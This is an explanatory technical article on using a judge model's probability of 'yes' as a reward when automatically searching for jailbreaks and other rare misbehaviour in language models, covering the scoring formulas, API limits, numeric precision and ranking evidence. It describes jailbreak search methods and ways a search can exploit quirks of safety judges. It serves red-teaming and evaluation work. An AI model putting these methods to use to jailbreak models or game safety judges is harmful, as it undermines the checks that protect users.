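# Using a judge model's probability of "yes" as a reward in adversarial search

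## Why read a judge's probability when every verdict is "no"?

Adversarial search is an automated search for inputs that make a language model misbehave. Developers run these searches before releasing a model because people can't write enough test prompts by hand to find rare failures. The misbehaviour might be a jailbreak, in which a carefully worded prompt gets the model to answer a request it was trained to refuse, or it might be deception or flattery in ordinary use. Most searches use a second language model, the judge, to decide whether a response shows the misbehaviour, and the judge usually answers "yes" or "no". When the behaviour is rare, nearly every answer is "no", so the answers alone don't show which attempts nearly worked. One remedy is to use the probability the judge gave to "yes" instead of its printed answer.

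Rare failures matter because so many people use these models. Pernice and Aranguri, researchers at MIT and the company Goodfire, give the example of a harmful behaviour that occurs once in a million responses. A test of 10,000 responses has about a 1% chance of containing it, but it will almost certainly appear by the time the deployed model has produced ten million.

### The parts of a search

In an adversarial search, a generator proposes inputs, the target model (the model under test) responds to each one, and the judge scores each response. A selection rule then keeps the inputs that scored well, or adjusts the generator to produce more like them, and the process repeats. A candidate is an input together with the target's response, and a round is the batch of candidates that the search scores before it updates anything.

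The generator can be a language model. *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to train one, called an investigator, with the judge's 0 to 100 score for the target's response as the reward. Other searches edit a prompt directly. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2025) collects a few responses to the current prompt, tries many versions that each differ by one small piece of text, and carries the best version into the next step.

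The same division of labour works for behaviours other than jailbreaks. Anthropic has run its open-source tool Petri on every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5 to look for tendencies such as deception and sycophancy. In Petri, the generator is an "auditor" model that holds a whole conversation with the target. Anthropic says the auditor can invent tools for the target, simulate their results and roll the conversation back, and that a judge then rates the transcript.

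### A round of nothing but "no"

If 1 candidate in 10,000 succeeds and the judge makes no mistakes, a round of 100 candidates has about a 99% chance (0.9999^100) of containing no success. A 95% chance of at least one success requires about 30,000 candidates, or 300 rounds, because 0.9999^30,000 is about 0.05. Until the first success, every round returns 100 "no" verdicts, whatever the generator tried. A round with one success still leaves the other 99 candidates tied.

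Ties stall the search because most selection rules work by comparison. A common choice for training the generator is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that grades each candidate against the others in its group. Candidate i, with reward r_i, gets the advantage

A_i = (r_i − r̄) / σ

where r̄ is the group's mean reward and σ its standard deviation. Training makes inputs with a positive advantage more likely and inputs with a negative advantage less likely. If all the rewards are equal, every numerator is zero and the generator's weights receive no push in any direction. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) calls these cases "zero-variance prompts".

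Larger groups help only if the behaviour is not too rare. *What Training Data Teaches RL Memory Agents* (2026) reports that groups of four gave no useful gradient in question answering when the reward was 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise. Groups of about 128 would probably have contained a match. A continuous reward, which gave partial credit for overlapping words, restored the differences in reward within each group. At a success rate of 1 in 10,000, however, even a group of 128 contains a success only 1.3% of the time.

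Other search methods have the same problem when every verdict is "no". A search that keeps its best candidate must choose at random because all the candidates tie. Geisler and colleagues score each response against the average of the others, so every score is zero when all the responses are equally harmless. They therefore add a small constant, which pushes the search away from the responses it has just collected. This keeps the search moving but doesn't show which failed attempt came closest.

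To study this situation, Burzyński and colleagues picked behaviours for which thousands of attempts on the original target had all failed. Reinforcement learning directly against that target then found nothing in 11 of 12 pairings of behaviour and target. Their judge could give any written score from 0 to 100, but this finer scale did not help because the judge's instructions gave no credit for generic discussion or for merely failing to refuse. Prospects are better when a search pursues several behaviours at once. One investigator design, trained on eight behaviours together against one of the same targets, averaged 56% success on behaviours outside its training set, perhaps because the easier ones supplied the early rewards.

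Another approach is to make the behaviour less rare. Burzyński and colleagues begin with a version of the target whose refusals they have weakened, and restore the refusals in steps as the investigator improves. In *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, a talk on work at the research organisation Transluce, Schwettmann describes sampling from a separate model and using those samples to compute a smoother reward, called the propensity bound. Both methods need a second model that shows the behaviour more readily. Reading the judge's probability gets more information from each verdict without such a model or any change to the target.

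### What the printed verdict leaves out

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Before each token, it computes a probability for every entry in its vocabulary. These next-token probabilities sum to 1. The software then either samples a token in proportion to its probability or takes the most probable one, which is called greedy decoding. It appends the token to the text and repeats the process. The probability of a whole text is the product of its tokens' probabilities. This product shrinks fast (200 tokens at 0.5 each give roughly 10^−60), so programs add the natural logarithms of the probabilities, called log-probabilities, instead of multiplying the probabilities themselves. A probability of 0.01 has a log-probability of about −4.6, and 0.001 has one of about −6.9.

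The judge generates its answer by the same process. The verdict token is the token that states the answer, and the sampled verdict is the "yes" or "no" that appears in the text. The soft score is the judge's probability of "yes" at the verdict token's position, normalised against its probability of "no".

If one candidate has a soft score of 0.001 and another has 0.01, greedy decoding prints "no" for both every time, and random sampling prints "no" for both about 99% of the time. But a single pass of the judge over each response gives the two scores, which differ by a factor of ten. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, call the sampled verdict a "one-bit degradation" of the score behind it. They study which of a model's answers to mathematics questions a person should review when there is time for only a few. They point out that only the order of the scores matters when the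 number of reviews is fixed, since any transformation that preserves the order selects the same answers. The same is true of a search that keeps its best few candidates, so it can use scores that are far too high or too low as long as their order is right.

GRPO also responds to the size of the gaps between scores, but only relative to the spread within the group. Because it divides by the standard deviation, four candidates with soft scores of 0.001, 0.001, 0.001 and 0.01 receive exactly the same advantages as four with rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 1. A slight preference in the judge therefore trains the generator as strongly as a large one. This also amplifies noise. If the candidate at 0.01 scored higher only because of an accident of wording, GRPO pushes the generator towards that wording just as strongly.

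When a judge's interface does not expose probabilities, a search can ask the judge the same question many times and count the answers. *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (2026) collects K independent votes and, if m of them are for the wanted label, sets the reward to log((m + 1)/(K + 2)). Small probabilities take many votes to estimate. A hundred votes will include at least one "yes" about 63% of the time if the response's probability of "yes" is 0.01, and about 10% of the time if it is 0.001. Those hundred calls give only a rough estimate of a probability that could be read from a single pass if the interface exposed it. If the judge decodes greedily, repeating the question adds no information, because every vote is the same.

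### Three probabilities that are easy to confuse

A soft score of 0.01 means that the judge gives "yes" a probability of 1%, not that the target misbehaves 1% of the time. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines the elicitation probability of an input, without reference to a judge, as the share of responses that show the behaviour when one samples the target repeatedly on that input. This share is continuous, although each response either shows the behaviour or does not. Jones and colleagues found many inputs with an elicitation probability above zero but below 0.01, including jailbreak attempts that look like plain failures.

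The soft score, by contrast, applies to one response that the target has already finished. It depends on the judge's training and the wording of its instructions, so replacing the judge changes the score even though the response stays the same.

The probability that a response really shows the behaviour is a frequency, even though the response is already there to read. It is the share of responses with the same judge score that would count as real instances on careful reading. If that share is about 1 in 100 for responses scored 0.01, and the match holds at other scores too, the judge is calibrated.

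A response's soft score can be very different from the input's elicitation probability. Suppose the target refuses an input 999 times in 1,000, so the elicitation probability is 0.001. The search draws one response, almost certainly a refusal. A short refusal might get a soft score of 0.0001, and one that discusses the forbidden topic at length might get 0.02, though neither shows the behaviour. If the search had drawn the one compliant response instead, the soft score might have been 0.97, but the elicitation probability would still be 0.001. Rewarding the soft score therefore assumes both that higher scores mark responses closer to the behaviour and that inputs producing nearer misses are better starting points for finding a success.

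Geisler and colleagues give the equation that ties the quantities together. For an input x and possible responses y,

P(harmful | x) = Σ P(harmful | x, y) · P(y | x)

with the sum running over all responses. Averaging a judge's scores over many responses to one input thus recovers the elicitation probability, on the assumption, which they state, that the judge is well calibrated. Rare behaviours put that assumption under strain. Let the true rate be 1 in 10,000, and let the judge give harmless responses an average score of 0.001, which looks like a negligible error. The average over all responses then comes out at about 0.0011, eleven times too high, and nearly all of it comes from harmless text.

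A "yes" can mislead in the same way. *Agentic Security* (2026) describes an automated test that reported many successful jailbreaks, most of which were refusals that quoted the harmful phrase. The scorer matched text patterns and was not a language model. *Agentic Security* also reports that typical scorers of that kind flag about 90% of real successes and 30% of harmless responses. At those rates, three in four flags are correct when half of all attempts succeed, but when only 1 in 10,000 succeeds, Bayes' rule gives more than 3,000 false flags for each correct one. Even if the scorer flagged only 1 in 1,000 harmless responses, there would still be about 11 false flags for each correct one.

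### Where the idea came from

Researchers were reading verdict probabilities before anyone used them to search for failures. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly et al., 2022) showed a model its own answer to a question, offered the options "(A) True" and "(B) False", and read the probability of each. It called the result P(True). This was poorly calibrated and tended to be near 0.5 when the prompt had no examples, but adding examples improved the calibration. *G-Eval* (Liu, Iter et al., 2023) applied a similar idea to grading. Models asked to grade a summary from 1 to 5 nearly always gave whole numbers, which produced many ties, so *G-Eval* weighted each grade by its probability and took the sum. On summaries this raised the average rank correlation with human ratings from 0.35 to 0.40 for GPT-3.5, but only from 0.50 to 0.51 for GPT-4, whose token probabilities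 were not available and had to be estimated from 20 samples. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) uses the same weighting on a scale of 0 to 100 to grade how well a model's responses agree with human values.

The step from grading to searching came with *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (Li, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025), which defined the investigator's reward as the log-probability that a verifier model gives to a chosen answer after reading the target's response. *Red-TTT* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the probability of "Yes" because, as explained above, a binary judgment is almost always zero on hard behaviours. This probability comes from the judge that accompanies HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, and is a main part of a reward that also includes graded ratings of the response.

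## How is the score computed from the judge's output?

Computing a soft score takes one pass of the judge. A program puts the target's response into a judge prompt and reads the judge's next-token probabilities at the position where the verdict belongs. It then picks out the spellings of "yes" and "no" and calculates the share of their combined probability that belongs to "yes". Some details of this calculation hardly affect ordinary grading but matter a great deal when "yes" has a probability of one in a million.

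### Fixing the position of the verdict

The probability of "yes" is informative only at the position where the judge gives its answer. If a judge tends to open with "Based on the transcript", nearly all the probability at the first position goes to "Based", and the little left on "Yes" and "No" depends more on how the judge starts its sentences than on the response it is grading.

Prompts usually instruct the judge to answer in one word, so that the verdict comes first in its reply. In *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had several models score the individual steps of AI agents in simulated household and shopping tasks. For one of these models, the open-weight Qwen3.8-27B, they switched reasoning off, asked for exactly one token (Yes or No, without spaces or punctuation) and ended the user's message with "Answer:". They then read the probabilities at the first position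 of the reply. A program can also prefill the judge's reply, meaning that it writes the opening words itself so that the verdict comes next. If the judge reasons before answering, the verdict comes later and its probability depends on the reasoning already written.

A new model version, tokeniser (the program that splits text into tokens) or prefill can shift the verdict's position without an error message. Gulati and Wunder also read their judge's internal activations at the verdict position, so they made their program stop whenever it could not rebuild the original prompt exactly. They recomputed every soft score and compared it with the value saved when the judge first ran, which caught an outdated file of probabilities that had passed all their version and settings checks.

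### Two formulas

At the verdict position, the judge computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary. A logit is a raw score that can take any value, and the softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities q:

q(v) = exp(z_v) / Σ_u exp(z_u)

Several tokens can state the same answer. "Yes", "yes" and "YES" are usually separate entries in the vocabulary, and so are the versions that begin with a space. Gulati and Wunder add up all the spellings of each answer:

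s_total = Σ q(yes tokens) / [Σ q(yes tokens) + Σ q(no tokens)]

Liu and colleagues use the simplest case of this formula, with one token for each answer.

Geisler and colleagues use single tokens instead of totals. They take the likeliest token that reads "yes" when capitalisation is ignored, call it p\*, and compare it with n\*, the likeliest token that reads anything else:

s_top = σ(log q(p\*) − log q(n\*)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−t)

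The function σ is the sigmoid, which converts log-odds back into a probability. The formula simplifies to q(p\*) / [q(p\*) + q(n\*)], so it also gives the share that belongs to "yes".

Suppose a judge gives "Yes" a probability of 0.004, "yes" 0.002, "No" 0.90 and "no" 0.08, with the remaining 0.014 spread over other tokens. The first formula gives 0.006 / 0.986, or about 0.0061. The second uses only "Yes" and "No" and gives 0.004 / 0.904, or about 0.0044. The table compares this case with three other invented ones.

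| Probabilities at the verdict position | s_total | s_top |
|---|---|---|
| Yes 0.004, yes 0.002, No 0.90, no 0.08 | 0.0061 | 0.0044 |
| Yes 0.0045, yes 0.0001, No 0.98 | 0.0047 | 0.0046 |
| Yes 0.30, yes 0.25, No 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| Yes 0.01, No 0.01, "I" 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.010 |

The formulas rank the first two cases in opposite orders. The total is higher in the first case, but the "yes" probability there is split between two spellings, which lowers s_top. A search using s_top could therefore raise its score slightly by shifting the judge's probability from one capitalisation to another.

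The third case shows why Geisler and colleagues chose single tokens. HarmBench, the benchmark they used, counts an attack as successful when the judge's greedy output is "yes" in any capitalisation. Here the greedy output is "No" because it is the likeliest single token, even though the two spellings of "yes" have a higher combined probability. Their formula exceeds 0.5 exactly when the greedy output is "yes", so a reward above 0.5 is equivalent to success on HarmBench.

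In the fourth case, the judge is about to write a sentence beginning with "I", perhaps to decline the task. The total formula leaves out that token and returns 0.50, far above the other candidates in a search where they all score below 0.01. The other formula returns 0.010 because "I" is the most likely token other than "yes". A program that uses totals can detect such cases by also recording the combined probability of all the "yes" and "no" tokens, which is 0.986 in the first case and 0.02 in the fourth.

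### Which tokens count as "yes" and "no"

Collecting the spellings of "no" by matching only the beginning of each token also picks up unrelated words. Gulati and Wunder found that 765 tokens in the vocabulary of Google's Gemma 3 match "no" under this rule, including " not" and " November". They compared the rule with exact matching for three judge models on two sets of mathematics problems.

The measure was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for a perfect ranking. In the worst of the six combinations, the two rules gave 0.6956 and 0.6946, and in the best they differed by about 0.00001. The stray tokens evidently have very little probability when the judge has been told to answer yes or no.

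When a judge is almost certain of "no", counting extra tokens as "no" barely changes the score, because the denominator is already close to 1. But extra tokens counted as "yes" can make up most of the score. For example, a rule that accepts anything beginning with "yes" also accepts "yesterday". If "yesterday" has a probability of 0.0000001 and the real spellings of "yes" add up to 0.00000001, then about nine tenths of the score comes from "yesterday". Gulati and Wunder's audit would not have shown this problem, because their judges were grading answers that were usually right, so "yes" was seldom so improbable.

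### When "yes" is missing from the list

A program that runs the judge locally can read the probability of every token, but commercial interfaces return only the most likely few. Open Responses' *Reference Endpoints* (2026), a specification for such interfaces, includes a setting called top_logprobs that controls how many tokens the interface returns at each position with their log-probabilities. Gulati and Wunder give 20 as the typical limit.

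Recomputing the scores from the top 20 tokens alone changed AUROC by at most 0.000092. In four of the six combinations, every top-20 list contained at least one verdict token. In the worst combination, only 7 of 4,883 lists contained none.

A much rarer "yes" can still fall off the list, because it must be more likely than the twentieth token. Other spellings of "no" and common sentence openings such as "The" can also take up places on the list. If the twentieth token has a probability of 0.0000005, a "yes" at 0.000001 makes the list but one at 0.00000001 does not. A search could therefore raise the probability of "yes" a hundredfold, from 0.0000000001 to 0.00000001, without changing what the interface returns.

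The program must then replace the missing value. Gulati and Wunder normalise over the remaining verdict tokens, so a list that contains "no" but not "yes" gives a score of exactly 0. All such candidates tie, and their log-odds are minus infinity. If the list contains neither answer, Gulati and Wunder assign a neutral 0.5. That is reasonable for ranking mathematics answers, but in a search for rare behaviour it would rank a candidate with an unreadable verdict above every near miss. The search should treat that candidate's score as missing, and can query the judge again. Geisler and colleagues' formula avoids the neutral value because, in practice, the list always contains a token other than "yes".

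The list does give an upper limit on a missing token's probability, because no missing token can be likelier than the twentieth. But this limit varies between candidates, so a search that used it as the score would reward candidates for making the judge's twentieth choice more likely, whatever that token was. Using the same floor for all missing values avoids these false differences but leaves the candidates with missing values tied.

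### Which commercial interfaces return probabilities

Several of the newest commercial models return no log-probabilities. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra without support for them on 3 September 2026, according to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026). Earlier models had the same restriction. *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes a GPT-5 series error message stating that reasoning models do not support log-probabilities. In *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, another user traces the policy back to o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model.

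Switching reasoning off sometimes makes log-probabilities available. In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a user reports getting them from both models with the reasoning effort set to "none". The list came back empty when the same request also forced the reply into a fixed data format, which would otherwise make the verdict easy to locate. OpenAI's *model guidance* states that GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna accept the "none" setting, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not, so GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna are the more promising GPT-6 models to test.

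Users of Google's models describe a similar change. In *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a user of Google's cloud service reports that requests to preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro stopped working on a particular day. *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.6 Flash returned no log-probabilities, but the older Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned them. *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)* reports that Google's newer Interactions interface also lacks the settings for requesting them. The third-party list *API Coverage* includes temperature and other sampling settings among the parameters of Anthropic's main interface, but nothing for log-probabilities.

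Open-weight models are the more dependable choice. Liu and colleagues read Qwen3.8-27B's token probabilities through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many model hosts. LangChain, a software library for building on language models, has a setting for the top log-probabilities in its clients for the hosting companies Fireworks and Together. Geisler and colleagues ran their judge themselves, using a fine-tuned version of the open-weight Llama 2 13B.

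Some companies now sell "decision models", which return a score directly. For a yes/no question, the score is a single number between 0 and 1. OpenAI's Decisions API, which became generally available on 22 October 2026, runs on GPT-6 Luna and takes up to 400 questions per request. Liu and colleagues found that two decision models, one from OpenAI and one from Perplexity, judged agents' steps more accurately than the general models they were built from and cost 28% to 43% less per score.

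OpenAI has not disclosed how it adapted GPT-6 Luna for this purpose, so the score may not be the probability of a verdict token. If an interface rounded scores to three decimal places, every score below 0.0005 would become zero. Anyone searching for rare behaviour would have to check that very small scores are ordered correctly before relying on them.

### Rounding and ties

Running the judge on one's own hardware removes the 20-token limit, but rounding still limits how finely the scores can separate candidates. Many models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with only 7 bits for the fraction. This gives 128 evenly spaced values between one power of two and the next, so logits between 16 and 32 come in steps of 16/128, or 0.125.

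When only one token is counted for each answer, the softmax denominator cancels and the log-odds are the "yes" logit minus the "no" logit. If both logits lie between 16 and 32, the log-odds must be a multiple of 0.125, and neighbouring scores differ by a factor of about 1.13 (e^0.125). Scores from 0.001 to 0.01 span about 2.3 in log-odds, so they can take only 18 or 19 different values. If a round has 100 candidates in that range, many must tie exactly. Adding up the probabilities of several spellings breaks some of the ties, because the sum can take more values than any single token's probability.

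Geisler and colleagues ran their judge in bfloat16. Gulati and Wunder used bfloat16 weights for GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and found many repeated scores. Gemma 3 12B produced 144 different scores for 1,319 answers, and Qwen2.5 7B produced 137, but Llama 3.1 8B produced 688 for 1,307 answers. They attributed the repeats to finite precision but didn't trace them to a particular step.

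Ties had little effect when the lowest-scoring 5% of answers were selected for review, because the tied group at the cutoff contained only one or two answers. Ties are more likely to matter in a search whose candidates are all similarly worded refusals, because their scores may fall within a few steps of each other.

Converting the logits to a 32-bit format afterwards does not restore the lost digits. The program has to carry out the judge's final multiplication, which produces the logits, at higher precision. Even then, rounding in the earlier layers leaves some noise, so a difference between two scores can be meaningless. Gulati and Wunder report that greedy decoding gave byte-for-byte identical text in only about 47% of repeated runs. Long mathematical solutions exaggerate the effect, since one changed token can alter everything after it, but a search should still score a few candidates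 twice to measure how much the scores vary.

A program also loses precision if it calculates the probability of "yes" as one minus the probability of "no". Just below 1, the values in a 32-bit format are about 0.00000006 apart, so the computer rounds a "no" probability of 0.99999999 to 1, and "yes" becomes zero. The format can store numbers as small as 0.00000001, so the program should read the log-probability of "yes" directly. It should do this at a temperature of 1, or before the software applies the temperature, because dividing the logits by a temperature divides the log-odds by the same number.

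### Probability or log-odds as the reward

A search can use the soft score s itself as the reward or convert it into log-odds:

L = log(s / (1 − s))

Raising the judge's probability of "yes" from 0.00000001 to 0.000001 adds about 4.6 to the log-odds, because the odds grow a hundredfold. Raising it from 0.01 to 0.5 adds almost exactly the same amount, even though the first increase is less than 0.000001 and the second is 0.49.

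Converting the probability to log-odds keeps the candidates in the same order, so the choice of reward matters only when the search averages rewards or responds to the gaps between them, as GRPO does. Suppose four candidates in a group have probabilities of 0.00000001, 0.000001, 0.0001 and 0.01. If the reward is the probability, the first three get nearly identical advantages of −0.59, −0.58 and −0.56, and the fourth gets 1.73. If the reward is the log-odds, the advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, so the generator learns a much stronger preference for the third candidate over the second.

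Geisler and colleagues ran into this weakness with the probability reward. Their HarmBench judges gave scores close to 0 or 1 and rarely anything between, which left the search with little guidance. They kept the probability scale and added scores for the first 20, 40 and 80 tokens of each response, so that a harmful opening could raise an attack's reward. Log-odds would have spread out the scores near 0 without these extra judge calls, but that would have helped only if the differences among those scores carried information about the responses.

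Log-odds can exaggerate meaningless differences between very small probabilities. A jump from 0.00000001 to 0.000001 caused by an accident of wording adds about 4.6 to the reward, as much as real progress from 0.01 to 0.5. Log-odds also have no lower limit, so one missing "yes" can dominate a group's average unless the search sets a floor. Moving from 0.99 to 0.9999 adds another 4.6, so the search still gains reward by making the judge more certain after the candidate has already succeeded. The logarithm of the score, which Li and colleagues used for their investigator, avoids this problem at the upper end. It is almost equal to the log-odds near zero but levels off as the score approaches 1.

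Probability works better than log-odds when a search averages scores over several responses to the same input. Suppose nine of ten responses to one input score 0.0001 and the tenth scores 0.9, while all ten responses to another input score 0.01. The first input has the higher average probability (0.09 against 0.01) but the lower average log-odds (−8.1 against −4.6), so a search using average log-odds would drop the input that had produced a likely success. Geisler and colleagues kept their reward between 0 and 1 so that its average could be read as the elicitation probability. A search can get the advantages of both by averaging the probabilities for each input and then taking the log-odds of that average.

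## Does the score still rank candidates that all received "no"?

A search that keeps its best few candidates only needs the soft scores to put candidates in the right order. Researchers have shown that the soft score orders items much better than the sampled verdict does, but mostly on collections with many positives and many negatives. In a search for rare behaviour, a round often contains no positives.

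### Ranking and calibration

A score can be perfectly calibrated and still be useless for ranking. If 1 candidate in 10,000 shows the behaviour, a judge that gives every candidate a probability of 0.0001 is calibrated, but the candidates all tie.

AUROC, the measure of ranking used in the previous section, applies to any set of positives and negatives. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) writes it as an average over all pairs of one positive and one negative, with half credit for ties. For P positives with scores s_i and N negatives with scores s_j,

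AUROC = (1 / PN) Σ_i Σ_j [1(s_i > s_j) + ½ · 1(s_i = s_j)]

where 1(·) is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Imagine a round of five candidates, one of which shows the behaviour. The judge gives that one a soft score of 0.03 and gives the others 0.04, 0.02, 0.001 and 0.0001. The positive outranks three of the four negatives, so the AUROC is 0.75. All five read "no" under greedy decoding, so the sampled verdicts tie and their AUROC is only 0.5.

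### Crowded scores, small ties

Gulati and Wunder measured how much the soft score adds to the yes-or-no verdict when ranking answers. Three open-weight models of 7 to 12 billion parameters answered the test questions from GSM8K and from MATH, a harder set of math problems. Each model then judged whether its own answers were correct. Correct answers counted as positives, and between 6% and 49% of the answers were wrong, depending on the model and the benchmark.

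| Judge and benchmark | Scores within 0.02 of 0 or 1 | Distinct scores / answers | Largest tied group | AUROC of sampled verdict | AUROC of soft score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, GSM8K | 96% | 144 / 1,319 | 64 | 0.703 | 0.848 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 96% | 137 / 1,319 | 58 | 0.582 | 0.873 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 75% | 688 / 1,307 | 17 | 0.545 | 0.697 |
| Gemma 3 12B, MATH | 95% | 418 / 4,883 | 173 | 0.602 | 0.822 |
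| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 89% | 668 / 4,949 | 162 | 0.614 | 0.848 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 68% | 1,686 / 4,466 | 74 | 0.522 | 0.696 |

Most scores are saturated, meaning they are close to 0 or 1, but they don't collapse into a few large groups of ties. With Gemma on GSM8K, 1,270 of the 1,319 scores lie within 0.02 of 0 or 1, yet the largest group of identical scores has 64 members. Scores of 0.0001 and 0.01 look the same on a chart that runs from 0 to 1, but a program can still sort them.

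The soft score has a higher AUROC than the verdict in all six rows, by between 0.145 and 0.291. Let a be the share of correct answers that received "yes" and b the share of wrong answers that received "no". For a randomly chosen pair of one correct and one wrong answer, the verdicts order the pair correctly with probability ab, reverse it with probability (1 − a)(1 − b), and tie otherwise. With half credit for ties, the verdict's AUROC is (a + b) / 2, which is its balanced accuracy. When the two verdicts differ, the soft score orders the pair the same way they do, so the whole gain comes from pairs in which both answers received the same verdict.

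That is encouraging for adversarial search, because the soft score can help rank answers that received the same verdict. But Gulati and Wunder do not separate the gain from pairs in which both answers received "yes" from the gain from pairs in which both received "no". In at least some of their settings, it may come almost entirely from the "yes" pairs. For example, if Qwen2.5 gave "yes" to 99% of its correct GSM8K answers, a verdict AUROC of 0.582 would mean that it gave "no" to only about 17% of the wrong ones. Among pairs of one correct and one wrong answer, both would then receive "yes" in about 82% of cases and "no" in only 0.2%.

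Low-precision arithmetic can create much larger groups of tied candidates than those in the table. Yang, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Evaluation Protocol for Low-Precision Retrieval*, tested models that rank documents by their relevance to a query. When one model computed its final softmax in bfloat16, so many documents tied that its score for the quality of the top ten results could vary by about 26 points out of 100, depending on how the ties were broken. Converting the logits to 32 bits before the softmax cut this range to about 1 point, because it stopped the softmax from discarding further digits.

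### Order that the soft score misses

The soft score does not use all the information inside the judge. Gulati and Wunder also trained a probe, a small classifier that uses the judge's internal activations to predict whether an answer is correct. They reran the judge prompt and recorded the output of every attention head (one of the parallel units in each layer that move information between tokens) at the position just before the verdict. They kept the 32 heads that best separated correct from wrong answers in the training data, fed their outputs to a small neural network, and averaged five versions of that network.

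The probe and the soft score each selected the 5% of answers that they ranked as most likely to be wrong. The probe caught more of the errors in all six settings, by 1.3 to 22.5 percentage points. The largest gain was for Gemma on GSM8K, where the probe's 66 selected answers included 39 of the 80 wrong ones, compared with 21 for the soft score. With Llama on MATH, almost half of all answers were wrong, so the selected 5% could contain at most about 10.1% of the errors. The probe reached that maximum, and the soft score caught 8.0%.

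A selection this small can give a different result from AUROC. With Qwen2.5 on GSM8K, the probe's AUROC was slightly below that of the soft score (0.858 against 0.873, a difference that could be chance), but it caught 40% of the errors at the 5% budget and the soft score caught 31%. Gulati and Wunder prove why this can happen. If π is the share of answers that are wrong, then

average share of errors caught = π/2 + (1 − π) · AUROC

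where the average runs over every possible budget from 0% to 100%. AUROC therefore gives as much weight to a reviewer who reads 80% of the answers as to one who reads 5%. A search that keeps 5 candidates out of 100 depends only on the top of its ranking, and a good AUROC does not guarantee that the top is in order.

The probe would be hard to use in a search for rare behaviour. It needed about 7,000 labelled answers for each model and benchmark, including hundreds of wrong ones, and a search that has found no successes has no positive examples to train it on. It also transferred poorly between benchmarks. When Gulati and Wunder trained it on one and tested it on the other, its AUROC fell by 0.04 to 0.27, and the soft score, which needs no labels, did better than the probe in five of six cases. The benchmarks also differed in numerical precision and maximum answer length, so the different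 questions may not explain the whole drop.

Another of their comparisons shows that a fairly good ranking may require little understanding. They trained a classifier on seven surface features of each answer, including its length and the number of digits in it. On Llama's MATH answers, the classifier reached an AUROC of 0.780, compared with 0.696 for Llama's own soft score. Long answers are presumably wrong more often because hard problems need more steps. If a judge's score followed length in the same way, it could rank a mixed collection well, but a search for higher scores would mostly produce longer responses.

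### Why a nearly binary reward gave little guidance

Gulati and Wunder's scores ranked answers well even though they were crowded together, whereas the nearly binary scores in Geisler and colleagues' attack gave the search little guidance. The two findings are compatible, mainly because the attack depends on the size of the gaps between scores, which AUROC ignores.

The attack weights each response by its reward minus the average of the others, and the small constant described earlier acts like one extra response with a reward of 0.1. If three responses score 0.00001, 0.0001 and 0.001, their weights are about −0.0337, −0.0336 and −0.0324. The weights keep the order of the scores, but a hundredfold difference in score changes the weight by only 4%, so the attack steers away from all three almost equally. A method that used only the ranks would treat the third response as clearly the best.

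The comparisons also differ in difficulty. Geisler and colleagues compare at most four responses to one prompt, which may all be similar refusals early in an attack. Gulati and Wunder rank more than a thousand answers to different questions, so some of their ranking may only separate easy questions from hard ones.

Some judges also give scores that are closer to binary than others. In *Memory Is a Derivation*, Liu and Zhao (2026) asked three models whether a note in an AI agent's memory followed from the agent's earlier conversations. One, from the Qwen3 family, gave graded scores. Gemma 4 31B gave the losing verdict so little probability that it fell outside the top 100 tokens in 84% to 99% of judgments. When Liu and Zhao recovered the exact probability of the losing verdict for 120 of these judgments, the median was about 0.0000000001. The near-binary scores therefore came from the model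 and not from the cut-off at 100 tokens.

Even on a log-odds scale, a search can't use differences that are smaller than the noise. Liu and Zhao ran every judgment twice. On the Qwen3 model, the log-odds typically differed by 0.2 to 0.5 between identical runs, which changes the odds by a factor of 1.2 to 1.6. A candidate at 0.0012 is therefore hard to distinguish from one at 0.001. On the other two models, the difference between runs was only about 0.00000001.

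### What a whole-range AUROC leaves out

AUROC only compares positives with negatives, so it doesn't measure how well a judge ranks negatives against each other. A judge could separate successes from failures perfectly and still rank the failures by length, politeness or topic. In a round with no successes, AUROC can't be computed, but the search still has to select which failures to build on.

The positives that a judge misses have little effect on the AUROC. Suppose 100 of 1,000 candidates show the behaviour, and the judge gives "yes" to 90 of them and "no" to the other 910 candidates, which it scores at random. The 90 detected positives outrank every negative, and the 10 missed ones outrank half of the negatives on average, so the AUROC is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95, even though the scores contain no information about which of the "no" candidates show the behaviour. If the 10 missed positives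 ranked below every negative, the AUROC would still be 0.90.

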